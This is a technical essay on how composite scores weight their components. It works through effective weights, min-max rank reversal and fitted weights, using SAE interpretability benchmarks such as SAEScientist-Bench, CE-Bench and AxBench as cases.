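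The Human Development Index combines income and life expectancy, so it implies a price for a year of life, which is the extra income that would keep a country's score constant if life expectancy fell by a year. For Zimbabwe, that price was $0.51, according to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*. When a country's income component is close to zero, a tiny rise in income increases it by a large proportion, which is enough to offset a lost year in a geometric mean. The United Nations reports had never discussed these trade-offs.

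However, a composite score with sensible exchange rates can still produce a poor ranking, so both are worth checking. Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, found that the kind of index Ravallion proposed as an alternative to the official one had more sensible exchange rates but ranked countries less sensibly.

### Effective weights

The standard work on effective weights comes from research on country and university indices. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011; published in a Royal Statistical Society journal in 2013) describes a dean who grades staff on publications, teaching and administration, with a weight of one third each. The three scores are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two each have a variance of 1. The squared correlation with the final grade is then 0.78 for publications and 0.016 for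 each of the others, a ratio of 49 to 1.

Giving all three the same variance does not fully solve the dean's problem. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each has a squared correlation of 0.66 with the grade, compared with 0.23 for publications. Staff who do well on one tend to do well on the other, so the grade follows those two more closely than it follows publications.

One measure of effective weight, which Paruolo and colleagues trace to work by the psychometricians Stanley and Wang in the late 1960s, is a component's share of the variance of the composite score:

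effective weight of component i = cov(wᵢxᵢ, y) / var(y)

The covariance in the numerator measures how much the weighted component and the score rise and fall together. The shares add up to 1, so they are easy to compare with the written weights. Paruolo and colleagues object that a share can be negative and that the measure assumes straight-line relationships. They prefer the average fraction by which the score's variance would shrink if the component were fixed. When the relationship is a straight line, this fraction equals the squared correlation from the dean's example.

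Paruolo and colleagues applied their measure to six published indices. In the 2008 university ranking of the Times Higher Education Supplement, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 20% but accounted for only 9% of the total influence. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ran from 11% to 33%, yet all four indicators were about equally influential because they were strongly correlated. Paruolo and colleagues call such weights "little more than cosmetic". They also cite the OECD's 2008 handbook on composite indicators in support of running statistical checks before taking an index at face value.

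A cruder check, which needs no statistics, is to drop one component, recompute the ranking and count the pairs of candidates whose order changes. This shows whether the component affects the ranking, which is usually what a reader wants to know.

### SAEScientist-Bench: three equal weights

SAEScientist-Bench, in which AI agents search an SAE for the latent that best matches a concept, publishes enough figures to run all three checks. Tan and colleagues set 20 tasks and chose an expert latent for each one as a reference. They score an agent's latent with these formulas:

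Rank = 100 × 2r_exp / (r_f + r_exp)

Activation = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

Steering = 100 × max(0, T_f − max(T_base, T_random)) / 4

Overall = (Rank + Activation + Steering) / 3

For Rank, the researchers sort all 131,072 latents by how strongly they activate on texts about the concept. The agent's latent has an average position of r_f and the expert latent has an average position of r_exp, so matching the expert gives a Rank score of 100, and the maximum is 200. AUROC is the chance that a text about the concept activates the latent more strongly than a control text, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, which becomes an Activation score of 0. The T values are the judge's ratings, from 0 to 4, for steering with the latent, no steering, and steering with a random direction.

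The first four columns of figures below are the published averages over all tasks. The last two, calculated from those averages, are a geometric mean and an average taken after rescaling each component so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1 (min-max normalisation).

| Agent | Overall | Rank | Activation | Steering | Geometric mean | Min-max average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 59.33 | 0.951 |
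| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 58.55 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 58.52 | 0.891 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 57.55 | 0.807 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.57 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 | 55.35 | 0.720 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.57 | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 | 51.33 | 0.442 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 51.96 | 0.582 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.34 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 | 47.71 | 0.212 |
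| GLM-5.2 | 52.27 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 | 46.13 | 0.175 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 43.15 | 0.000 |

The expert latents average 100 on Rank, 98.92 on Activation and 57.75 on Steering, for an Overall score of 85.56.

Each component has a stated weight of one third. The next table shows their actual influence among the ten agents, again calculated from the published averages.

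| Component | Spread (best minus worst) | Share of variance | Squared correlation with Overall | Pairs that change order without it (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 28.4 | 63% | 0.91 | 5 |
| Activation | 9.6 | 19% | 0.88 | 0 |
| Steering | 10.9 | 17% | 0.58 | 2 |

Rank accounts for nearly two thirds of the variance in the Overall score because the agents differ more on it than on the other components. Its wider range of 0 to 200 is not the direct cause, since no agent averages above 75.35. Without Rank, Opus 5 would fall from second place to fourth and Sol would rise from seventh to fifth.

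A component can correlate strongly with the total without being needed. Activation's squared correlation with the Overall score is almost as high as Rank's, but removing Activation doesn't change any agent's position. Agents that do well on Activation also tend to do well on Rank (a correlation of 0.80) and Steering (0.88), so Rank and Steering alone put the agents in the same order.

Rank's dominance of the plain average would be justified if a point of Rank were worth as much as a point of Steering, since the agents differ most on Rank. But Tan and colleagues don't argue that the points are worth the same, and they regard causal steering as the most rigorous of the three tests, even though it contributes the smallest share of the variance.

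### The same results under other formulas

Kimi K3 comes first in the plain average, the geometric mean and the min-max average, but lower positions change. GPT-5.6 Sol beats Gemini 3.8 Flash on Activation and Steering, but Gemini's 17.8-point lead on Rank puts it ahead in the plain average. Sol passes Gemini in the other two. Claude Sonnet 5 also passes Claude Opus 5 in the min-max average, by 0.891 to 0.889.

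The geometric mean is taken over each agent's averages across the 20 tasks. If it were computed for each task separately, it would be zero whenever steering had no effect, as happened to seven of the ten agents in one run of the Portuguese task. An agent's total would then depend heavily on how many zeros it had.

Kimi K3's lead at the top is also small, at 0.41 points over Opus 5. The standard deviation of its own Overall score across three runs is 1.87. A later check deals with variation between runs properly, but a lead this small gives little reason to prefer either agent.

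The lead also depends on weights that do not appear in the formula. The 20 tasks consist of six on languages, two on everyday concepts, eight on professional texts and four on specialised reports. Because every task counts equally, professional texts have four times the weight of everyday concepts. Kimi K3 averages 82.7 on the professional tasks, compared with 73.4 for Opus 5, but on the reports it averages 53.1, compared with 71.5 for Opus 5. If the four categories counted equally, Opus 5 would lead by 65.0 to 64.1. The same check is worth repeating for any SAE score averaged over concepts, layers or datasets, because the choice of what to include also sets weights.

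Tan and colleagues do not test other weightings. In an appendix, they compare their scores with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking of AI models, for the four models for which they had matching figures. The rank correlation is 0.80 for the Overall score, 1.00 for Activation, and 0.40 for both Rank and Steering. The Overall correlation is below 1.00 only because the score places Gemini above Sol. Using the geometric mean or min-max instead swaps those two and raises the correlation to 1.00. A correlation with an outside ranking can therefore depend on how the researcher scaled the components. The higher correlation is not a good reason to choose either formula, because there are only four models and the index does not measure skill at finding latents.

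The researchers acknowledge the limits of their average. They state that the three scores capture complementary qualities, and they evaluate each one separately. They also explain that Sol trails the leaders mainly because of its low Rank score. A reader who also reads the three columns separately avoids most of the problems described above.

### What a point costs

A one-point gain in one component of the Overall score offsets a one-point loss in another, but a point represents a different amount of improvement in each. Above the guessing level, an increase of 0.01 in AUROC adds 2 points to Activation, while an increase of one grade from the judge adds 25 points to Steering. When a latent improves by one position in the dictionary, the number of points it gains depends on its starting position.

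In the Portuguese task, the expert latent has an average position of 13. Moving from 13th place to 12th adds 4 points to the Rank score, the same number of points as a gain of 0.02 in AUROC or 0.16 of a grade adds, but moving from 643rd to 543rd adds only 0.7. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a latent with an average position of about 643, within the top 0.5% of the dictionary. This latent matched the expert's perfect Activation score and beat it on Steering, 88.75 to 85.00, but its Rank score was 3.97, so its Overall score was 64.24 compared with the expert's 95.00. Claude Opus 4.8 chose a latent that was worse than Sol's on both Activation and Steering, yet it scored higher overall (68.9) because its Rank score was 30.8.

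Tan and colleagues use this same case to defend the Rank component, arguing that Sol's latent separates the texts cleanly but activates too weakly to be a primary representation of the concept. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but their argument doesn't explain why weak activation should lower the overall score by about 32 points when the latent steers the model better than the expert does.

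A constructed case shows the opposite problem. Suppose that the expert latent for some concept has an average position of 40, and an agent submits a latent with an average position of 2, perfect selectivity and no steering effect:

Rank = 100 × 80 / 42 = 190.5

Overall = (190.5 + 100 + 0) / 3 = 96.8

This is above the expert latents' average of 85.56, although the latent cannot steer the model at all. The bonus for beating the expert on Rank more than makes up for the missing Steering score. This bonus can be larger for concepts whose expert latent is less prominent. If the expert latent is always in first place, no latent can score above 100 on Rank, but if its average position is 40, a latent in first place scores 195. In the Portuguese task, a perfectly selective latent that was always in first place but had no steering effect would score 95.2, just above the expert's 95.0.

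Capping Rank at 100 would reduce the constructed latent's score from 96.8 to 66.7. There is no sign in the averages that any agent benefited from the bonus, but an automated search that optimizes the Overall score could find it.

### Components that hardly vary

A component can also have a large weight but almost no influence. One example is the share of inactive latents, 1 − L0/width. At a width of 65,536, it falls only from 0.9997 to 0.9969 when L0 rises from 20 to 200. In an equally weighted sum, a gain of 0.003 in autointerp would offset this tenfold increase in active latents.

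*SFC-Score* (2026) combines this form of sparsity with two other components in a weighted harmonic mean. Fidelity is the similarity in direction between activation vectors and their reconstructions. Completeness is the share of a model's behaviour that survives when only the part of the activations that the dictionary can represent is kept. The paper needs to be treated with caution because it is an anonymous manuscript with no sign of peer review, and its conference template still has a placeholder for the conference's name. Its tests also use small artificial networks, with dictionaries from a standard matrix decomposition instead of trained SAEs.

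The main test uses a dictionary of only 48 latents. Across its eight settings, the number of active latents falls from 48 to about 3, so sparsity rises from 0 to 0.938 and has plenty of influence on the score. At a width of 65,536 and a fidelity of 0.90, increasing L0 from 20 to 200 would lower the score only as much as a fall in fidelity of about 0.002. Equal changes in sparsity and fidelity have roughly the same effect on the score in this region, but sparsity barely changes, so it cannot affect the ranking much.

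The next table gives three of the eight settings, with scores recomputed from the manuscript's components. The weights are listed in the order sparsity, fidelity, completeness. Bold marks the best of all eight settings.

| Target sparsity | Sparsity | Fidelity | Completeness | 1:1:1 | 5:1:1 | 1:5:1 | 1:1:5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.688 | 0.958 | 0.988 | 0.854 | 0.751 | **0.911** | 0.926 |
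| 85% | 0.833 | 0.907 | 0.988 | **0.905** | 0.862 | 0.906 | **0.951** |
| 95% | 0.938 | 0.777 | 0.988 | 0.891 | **0.917** | 0.822 | 0.944 |

The best setting changes with the weights on sparsity and fidelity. By the manuscript's count, all eight settings are on the Pareto front, which means that no setting matches or beats another on every component while beating it on at least one. The measurements therefore do not pick a winner, and the weights make the whole choice. (To three decimals, the three densest settings are tied on fidelity and completeness, so two of them are on the front only because of differences too small to appear in the published figures.)

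Completeness, by contrast, is 0.988 at every setting, so multiplying its weight by five raises the scores but leaves the ranking the same as with equal weights. The 1:1:5 version is therefore no more useful than equal weights for someone who cares most about completeness.

An effective weight can also be negative. In a plain average of the three components over these eight settings, sparsity's share of the variance is 118%, fidelity's is −18% and completeness's is zero. The minus sign means that settings with a higher average tend to have lower fidelity, even though fidelity has a positive weight. This can easily happen with real SAEs, because a lower L0 usually worsens the reconstruction. A negative effective weight is a sign of a trade-off between components, and a researcher who finds one should look at the components separately before trusting the total.

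A small difference in sparsity can determine which dictionary scores higher when everything else is nearly equal. A second test in the manuscript varies the size of the dictionary while keeping sparsity close to 0.5. A dictionary of 63 latents has higher fidelity than one of 48 (0.992 against 0.980) and higher completeness (0.998 against 0.988). It also covers 95% of the true circuit, the part of the artificial network that produces the output, while the smaller dictionary covers 79%. Yet its score is slightly lower, 0.742 against 0.744, because its sparsity is 0.492 instead of 0.500. With sparsity at 0.5, perfect fidelity and completeness would give a score of only 0.75, so improvements in them can add little.

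### Min-max normalisation and rank reversal

Min-max normalisation is a common response to unequal spreads. It replaces each value x with (x − min) / (max − min), where min and max are the lowest and highest values among the candidates. In SAEScientist-Bench, this brings the shares of variance close to equal, at 34% for Rank, 36% for Activation and 30% for Steering. Min-max normalisation does not guarantee equal shares, because, as Paruolo and colleagues note, two components with the same range can still have different variances.

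The drawback is that the extreme candidates set the exchange rates for all the others. With the ten agents in the table, a point of Rank is worth 0.38 points of Steering, the ratio of the two spreads (10.93/28.43). Now add an invented eleventh agent with a Rank of 50, an Activation of 85 and a Steering of 0. The spread in Steering becomes 31.47, so a point of Rank is now worth 1.11 points of Steering. The new agent finishes last, but three pairs of other agents change places:

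| Pair | Ten agents | With the eleventh agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | Sonnet 5, 0.891 to 0.889 | Opus 5, 0.938 to 0.927 |
| Grok 4.6 and Opus 4.8 | Grok 4.6, 0.807 to 0.720 | Opus 4.8, 0.818 to 0.807 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sol, 0.582 to 0.442 | Gemini, 0.622 to 0.608 |

This is called rank reversal, and it happened earlier when a change in the third SAE reversed the order of SAEs M and N. A poor SAE widens the range of whichever component it does worst on, which shrinks the scaled differences between the good SAEs on that component. A control SAE, which is random, untrained or deliberately damaged, is especially likely to do this. Researchers should still run controls, but they should not use a control's results to set the range unless the control will serve as a fixed zero point in every comparison.

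Standardisation, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, equalises the variances but also depends on the candidates. Paruolo and colleagues add that it can work poorly when a few values are far from the rest. Fixed limits, such as 0.71 and 1 for autointerp, keep the exchange rates the same across comparisons, although the effective weights still vary with the candidates.

A researcher might instead adjust the weights until each component has the intended influence. Paruolo and colleagues tried this for five of their indices, using squared correlations to measure influence. For four of them, the only weights that worked included negative ones, which would penalise a country or university for doing better on a component that is supposed to raise its score. This happened because the components were correlated with each other. SAE measures are correlated too, often through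 L0, so a designer may have to drop or merge components to get the intended balance.

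## Check where the weights came from: the case of CE-Bench

A designer with no argument for a particular weight can fit it by choosing the value that makes the composite score agree best with an established benchmark. Gulko and colleagues set a weight this way in CE-Bench, their test of how interpretable an SAE's latents are. A fitted weight can work well, but it depends on the SAEs and the units used to fit it.

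### How CE-Bench computes its score

The test uses 5,000 pairs of short stories. The researchers filtered more than 117 million entries in WikiData, a public database, down to about 16,000 familiar subjects, then drew 1,000 at random and reviewed them by hand. GPT-4.1 then wrote five pairs of stories for each subject. One story shows the subject in an extreme form and the other shows its opposite. For "computer", the first is about an immensely powerful machine and the second about a device that cannot add two numbers.

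The calculation has four steps:

1. Run both stories through the language model and the SAE, and average each latent's activation over the tokens of each story. This gives two vectors, V₁ and V₂, with one entry per latent.
2. Compute the contrastive score, C = max |V₁ − V₂|, which is the largest difference on any one latent.
3. Compute the independence score, I = max |(V₁ + V₂) − A|, where A is the average of V₁ + V₂ over all 5,000 pairs.
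4. Combine them as C + I − αS, where S is a sparsity term and α is its weight.

Keeping only the largest entry of a vector, called max pooling, means that a single latent, out of as many as 65,000, determines C for a pair of stories. Gulko and colleagues reason that an SAE with meaningful latents should have at least one that responds very differently to the two stories, and one that responds to this subject differently than to most other subjects.

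### How the researchers chose α

Gulko and colleagues tried several values of α and kept the one whose scores agreed best with SAEBench's autointerp scores, which were available for 48 of their SAEs. The table shows three measures of agreement. The first is the share of the 1,128 pairs of SAEs ranked in the same order by both scores, which would be about 50% for a random ranking. Spearman correlation compares the two rankings as a whole, and Pearson correlation measures how close the two sets of scores come to a straight-line relationship.

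| Formula | Correctly ordered pairs | Number of pairs | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 65.07% | 734 | 0.43 | 0.5149 |
| I | 70.92% | 800 | 0.57 | 0.5900 |
| −S | 70.92% | 800 | 0.58 | 0.5426 |
| C + I | 70.12% | 791 | 0.55 | 0.6048 |
| C + I − S | 75.53% | 852 | 0.68 | 0.6176 |
| C + I − 0.25 × S | 77.30% | 872 | 0.71 | 0.7046 |

The researchers used the same 48 SAEs to choose α and to measure how well it worked. They also ran CE-Bench on 45 other SAEs, but could not test α on them because those SAEs had no public SAEBench scores.

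Fitting one number to 48 SAEs limits overfitting, and changing α from 0.25 to 1 changes the count by only 20 pairs. But the researchers also used these SAEs to compare pooling methods and formulas, so 77.30% is probably somewhat too high. Chanin reran SAEBench's metrics with new random seeds and found that the target is noisy too.

Ranking the SAEs by sparsity alone (S), without using the stories, predicts the target about as well as C + I, the formula without a penalty. S orders 800 pairs correctly, and C + I orders 791. The full formula orders 72 more pairs correctly than S alone, so the stories do add information, at least on the SAEs used for fitting.

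Most of that information seems to come from I. In an earlier version of the paper, Gulko and colleagues fitted all the weights by linear regression. The regression ordered 852 pairs correctly with I and S as inputs, and 857 when C was added.

### A relation that the formula creates

Gulko and colleagues report that SAEs with a higher S get lower CE-Bench scores. This is partly true by construction, because the formula subtracts S. The published correlations are enough to work out how much of the relation the formula creates. The Pearson correlation between C + I − αS and the autointerp score is

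r(α) = (r₁ + αk × r₂) / √(1 + α²k² + 2αkρ)

Here r₁ is the correlation for C + I (0.6048) and r₂ is the correlation for −S (0.5426). The two unknowns are k, the standard deviation of S divided by that of C + I, and ρ, the correlation between C + I and −S. The table gives r(0.25) = 0.7046 and r(1) = 0.6176, and solving these two equations gives k ≈ 4.8 and ρ ≈ 0.31.

C + I has a correlation of only about −0.31 with S, while the full score has a correlation of about −0.85. Even if C + I were uncorrelated with S, the full score's correlation with S would still be −0.77. The effective weight of S is 57% of the score's variance, which is more than its written weight of 0.25 suggests.

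The earlier version has a related circularity. It justifies subtracting S partly by the negative relation between sparsity and interpretability in its own results, but those results came from the regression, which already had S as an input. The Spearman correlation of 0.58 between −S and SAEBench's autointerp score is better evidence for the penalty, because that score does not contain S.

The finding that wider SAEs score higher needs similar caution. C and I are each the largest of many values, and the maximum tends to rise with the number of values, even if the extra latents mean nothing. Klotz and colleagues corrected for a similar advantage by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE. Doing this at each width would show how much of CE-Bench's trend remains. The widest SAEs also had the lowest S, so the penalty favoured them too.

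### The units inside α

C and I are in units of latent activation. If S is a count of active latents, α is the amount of activation worth giving up for one fewer active latent, and its value depends on how large the activations are.

Suppose SAE P has a C + I of 300 and an S of 40, and SAE Q has 320 and 160. With α = 0.25, P wins by 290 to 280. If all the activations were twice as large and S stayed the same, C + I would be 600 for P and 640 for Q, and Q would win by 600 to 590. Doubling α to 0.5 would restore the original order. As with the loophole in the training loss, halving the length of every direction can double the activations without any real change in the SAE.

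The fitted value may not carry over to other layers or models, because all 48 SAEs in the fit were trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Most of them (36) have about 65,000 latents. Gulko and colleagues then applied α = 0.25 to SAEs with 16,000 latents at six depths, from layer 0 to layer 25, and concluded that middle layers such as 10 and 15 are the most interpretable. In the earlier version, which used the regression weights, they had found layers 10 to 25 about equally interpretable. The change of formula may not be the only reason their conclusion changed.

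Changing how the components are calculated also changes their units. Gulko and colleagues compared max pooling with mean pooling (the average over all latents) and with an outlier count (the number of latents more than one standard deviation from the mean). The table gives the share of correctly ordered pairs in each version of the paper.

| Pooling | Regression weights (earlier version) | α = 0.25 (published version) |
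|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 75.98% | 77.30% |
| Mean | 71.01% | 70.92% |
| Outlier count | 72.34% | 56.29% |

With α = 0.25, the mean-pooled score gives the same results as −S alone on all three measures of agreement, to the last published digit. This is probably because averaging over thousands of mostly inactive latents makes C and I so small that S determines the ranking. If so, the published comparison of max and mean pooling is in effect between max pooling with a penalty and the penalty alone. Mean pooling also did poorly with the regression weights, though, so the preference for max pooling still looks right.

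The outlier count did much worse with the fixed α than with the regression, which could rescale or even reverse the weights on C and I. A weight fitted to maxima has no clear meaning for counts, so a fair comparison of pooling methods requires fitting α separately for each one.

### Which values were normalised

The published version describes a normalisation step that does not fit its results. Gulko and colleagues write that they apply min-max normalisation to the vectors before max pooling. If they did this within each vector, the largest entry would always become 1, so C and I would both be 1 for every SAE and C + I could not rank the SAEs.

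CE-Bench might instead have normalised each latent across the story pairs, which would fit its stated aim of putting latents on a comparable scale. But no value could then exceed 1 either, and its worked example for "computer" has a C of 109.27 and an I of 195.90. The earlier version of the paper describes no normalisation, yet it reports the same two values and the same 70.12% for C + I. The published results therefore most likely use unnormalised activations.

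Neither version gives a formula or a unit for S, either, and the earlier one states only that the values come from the released SAEs. S probably rises with L0, because the penalty improves agreement with autointerp, and Karvonen and colleagues found that a low L0 tends to help autointerp. A high "sparsity" in CE-Bench would then mean a less sparse SAE. The estimate that S varies 4.8 times as much as C + I also suggests that S is a count. If C + I differs by tens between SAEs, S must differ by hundreds, which is possible for a count of active latents but not for a fraction of the width.

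The method section also leaves out how the results for 5,000 story pairs are combined into one C and one I for an SAE. Anyone who wants to reuse α = 0.25 should take these definitions from the released code, or fit a new α.

### The case for CE-Bench

Once the CE-Bench stories exist, computing the score requires only the language model and the SAE, so it takes little compute and, unlike an autointerp score, gives the same result every time. Gulko and colleagues recommend using CE-Bench as a lightweight filter during SAE development and reporting several metrics in a final evaluation. They acknowledge that their stories are synthetic, cover a limited range of text and may favour SAEs that capture GPT-4's style.

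The correlations support using CE-Bench as a filter. C + I still has a correlation of about 0.55 with the autointerp score after a linear adjustment for S. This matters because researchers often compare SAEs with a similar L0, where S hardly differs and C + I determines the ranking.

In the published version's appendix, the researchers make the stronger claim that CE-Bench approximates SAEBench's rankings "with no supervision". That is true of C + I, which orders 70.12% of pairs correctly, but the 77.30% result depends on an α that they tuned to SAEBench's scores. In the earlier version, they warned that fitting to those scores could pass on the biases and noise of the language-model judge. The same warning applies to α, though less strongly because only one weight is fitted.

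### How to fit weights soundly

Fitting makes sense when the target is close to what the user cares about. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Define every component and its unit before fitting, and state the unit of each weight. If a component's definition changes, fit its weight again.
2. Set some SAEs aside. Use the others to make every choice that depends on the target, including the pooling method and the form of the formula, and report agreement only on the SAEs set aside.
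3. Set aside whole architectures as well. SAEs of one design that differ only in L0 are close relatives, so a random split puts similar SAEs on both sides. With the six architectures in CE-Bench, a researcher could fit α on five, test it on the sixth and repeat this for each one. A score meant for other layers or widths needs a test there too, for example by running autointerp on some of the 45 SAEs that lack a score.
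4. Score each component alone on the same held-out SAEs, and report how much the composite score improves on the best of them. Repeat the comparison among SAEs with similar L0, so that sparsity alone cannot explain the agreement.
5. Put an interval on α. Draw 48 SAEs at random from the 48, allowing repeats, fit α again, and do this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the fitted values form the interval. The draws should be of SAEs and not of pairs, because each SAE appears in 47 pairs and the pairs are not independent.

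The interval shows which rankings depend on the fit. SAE P from the example above beats SAE Q only if α is greater than (320 − 300) / (160 − 40), or about 0.17. If the interval ran from 0.1 to 0.5, either SAE could be the better one, and the researcher should report them as tied.

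## Check how judge ratings are averaged: the steering score of AxBench

When a language-model judge grades steered texts on several qualities, the researcher has to average the grades across both qualities and texts. The result depends on which average is taken first, the numbers assigned to the grades, and how the formula treats the lowest grade. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues' steering benchmark, these choices affect a dispute over how well SAEs can steer a model.

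### How AxBench scores a steered text

Wu and colleagues tested steering at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they took 500 descriptions of SAE latents from the public website Neuronpedia and used each as a concept to steer towards. For every concept, they drew ten general instructions and had the steered model answer each in up to 128 tokens.

GPT-4o-mini graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three qualities, with a separate prompt for each:

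- Concept: how well the text incorporates the concept, regardless of grammar or logic.
- Instruction: how closely the text relates to the topic of the instruction, regardless of grammar or coherence.
- Fluency: how naturally the text reads, regardless of relevance.

The text's overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which counts as 0 if any grade is 0. The score can take only five values. Three 1s give 1, one 2 and two 1s give 1.2, two 2s and one 1 give 1.5, and three 2s give 2. The other 19 of the 27 combinations give 0 because they contain a 0.

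The researchers had also tried asking the judge for one grade covering both the concept and the instruction, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. They added the fluency grade because a steered model can get high grades on the other two by producing disconnected words that relate to the concept and the instruction but make no sense. Such a text could get 2 for both concept and instruction, since both prompts tell the judge to ignore grammar.

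The harmonic mean prevents this. An arithmetic mean would give the disconnected words (2 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1.33, more than a readable text with three 1s, while the harmonic mean gives them 0. The harmonic mean also gives no credit to an unsteered model that answers well but never mentions the concept. Its grades are 0, 2 and 2, which again give 1.33 with an arithmetic mean and 0 with a harmonic mean.

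### Averaging before or after the harmonic mean

Suppose a method produces two texts with the grades (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2) for concept, instruction and fluency. If the researcher takes the harmonic mean of each text's grades, both texts score 0, and so does the method. If the researcher first averages each grade across the two texts, the averages are 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.2.

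Papers that report AxBench scores differ on whether to take the harmonic mean before or after averaging over texts. Wu and colleagues describe the harmonic mean as a score for a generated text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, specify both steps, taking a harmonic mean for each text and then an ordinary mean over the texts. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, instead average each grade over the five test texts for a concept, then take the harmonic mean of the three averages.

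Averaging the grades across texts before combining them never gives a lower score than combining them for each text first, and it can give a much higher one when different texts fail in different ways. This can easily happen in steering, because the same strength may be too weak for one instruction and too strong for another. The table shows an example with five invented texts.

| Text | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
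|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

The harmonic mean of the averages 0.4, 1.4 and 1.6 is 0.78, almost four times the 0.2 that results from scoring each text separately. Anyone who compares scores from the two papers could wrongly attribute this kind of gap to a better steering method.

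A user wants a single answer that contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads well, and scoring each text separately comes closer to measuring that. Averaging first also partly reopens the loophole. A method that produces disconnected concept words half the time, with grades of (2, 0, 0), and does nothing the other half, with grades of (0, 2, 2), would score 1.0 without producing one acceptable text. But averaging first makes the score less sensitive to one harsh grade from the judge. A researcher who has stored the grades can report both versions without running the judge again.

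### What the middle grade is worth

The grades are ordinal, meaning the judge's prompts define their order but not the distances between them. A concept grade of 1 means the text incorporates the concept "minimally or awkwardly", and a 2 means it does so more fully and naturally. The formula treats a 1 as worth exactly half of a 2.

The value given to the middle grade can change which of two methods scores higher. Suppose method A always gets (1, 1, 1), while method B gets (2, 2, 2) on 55% of texts and at least one zero on the rest. A then scores 1.0 and B scores 1.1. If the middle grade is worth 1.5 instead of 1, A's score rises to 1.5 while B's stays at 1.1. A overtakes B once the middle grade is worth more than 1.1, and the prompts don't rule out such a value.

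The harmonic mean also relies on the lowest grade being a true zero. If the judge used 1, 2 and 3 for the same three grades, a text with two top grades and one bottom grade would score 3/(1/3 + 1/3 + 1) = 1.8, close to the 2.0 for a text with three middle grades. The lowest grade is a natural zero for concept and instruction, because the prompts define it as no presence or no relation. It is less clearly a zero for fluency, where it covers text that is "incomprehensible or repetitive", since text can be more or less repetitive.

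The share of texts without a zero and the share with three 2s don't depend on how far apart the grades are. For method A, these shares are 100% and 0%, while for method B both are 55%. A is therefore reliable but mediocre, while B either succeeds completely or fails.

### What a zero hides

A single zero makes the whole score zero, so a text graded (2, 2, 0) scores the same as one graded (0, 0, 0). An AxBench score therefore mainly measures how often the judge gives a text no zeros. When the other two grades are above zero, raising the third from 0 to 1 adds between 1.0 and 1.5 to the score, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds only between 0.2 and 0.5.

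Jørgensen and Hansen give two examples that show what this leaves out. They asked a model for the history of Walt Disney while steering it with a latent they had labelled as ornithology. The model described Disney as a plain, mousey-looking bird who grew up alongside finches and sparrows. The judge gave 1 for fluency, 1 for instruction and 0 for concept, so the text scored 0. A concept rating of 1 would have raised the score to 1.0, half of the maximum. They also asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, while steering with a "China" latent, and the model wrote a readable guide to Beijing. The guide got 2 for concept and 0 for instruction, so it also scored 0.

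The researchers found several other texts in which the judge gave 0 for a concept that was present or closely related. They also ran a small trial with Danish bachelor students, who tended to give some higher grades than GPT-4o-mini. The trial found no clear evidence that the judge favours one steering method over another, but it was too small to settle this.

*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) reports how far the harmonic mean can fall below one of its components. Its language-model agent analyses activations using a searchable database and simple vector arithmetic. To get a direction for an AxBench concept, the agent writes 25 sentences that differ mainly in whether they contain the concept, then subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. On ten concepts, the agent's directions averaged 0.78 for concept relevance but only 0.20 for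 the harmonic mean. The SAE's latents averaged 0.42 for concept relevance and 0.02 for the harmonic mean.

The joint scores show that few texts were good on all three qualities, but not whether the others failed on fluency or on relevance to the instruction, or how badly. A researcher who wants to improve the directions needs to know this. The veto also changes the size of the agent's lead over the SAE, which is less than twofold on concept relevance but tenfold on the joint score. Balasubramanian and Feizi list the tenfold figure among their contributions. If the SAE's joint score rose from 0.02 to 0.04, the ratio would fall to five.

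Another problem with comparing 0.78 with 0.20 is that the two figures may come from different steering strengths, because Balasubramanian and Feizi report the best value of each measure for every concept. A strength that puts the concept into every sentence may also ruin the text.

### Choosing the steering strength with the same score

AxBench uses its composite score both to set the steering strength and to grade the result. Wu and colleagues steer by adding a direction to the activations, with a strength equal to a factor times the largest activation recorded for that direction. For each concept, they tried 14 factors on five of the ten instructions, kept the factor with the highest composite score, and reported results on the other five. This split keeps the choice of factor from directly inflating the reported score, but the formula still influences the texts being graded, because a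 formula that gave fluency less weight could select a stronger intervention.

The qualities do conflict. Wu and colleagues found that a larger steering factor lowered the instruction grade for every method. The concept grade rose and then fell in the earlier layers and mostly kept rising in the later ones. Shafran and Geva (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. In the four language models they steered, as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the increase in next-token probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already the most likely. A concept that does not suit the instruction would then be hard to introduce without making the text less fluent.

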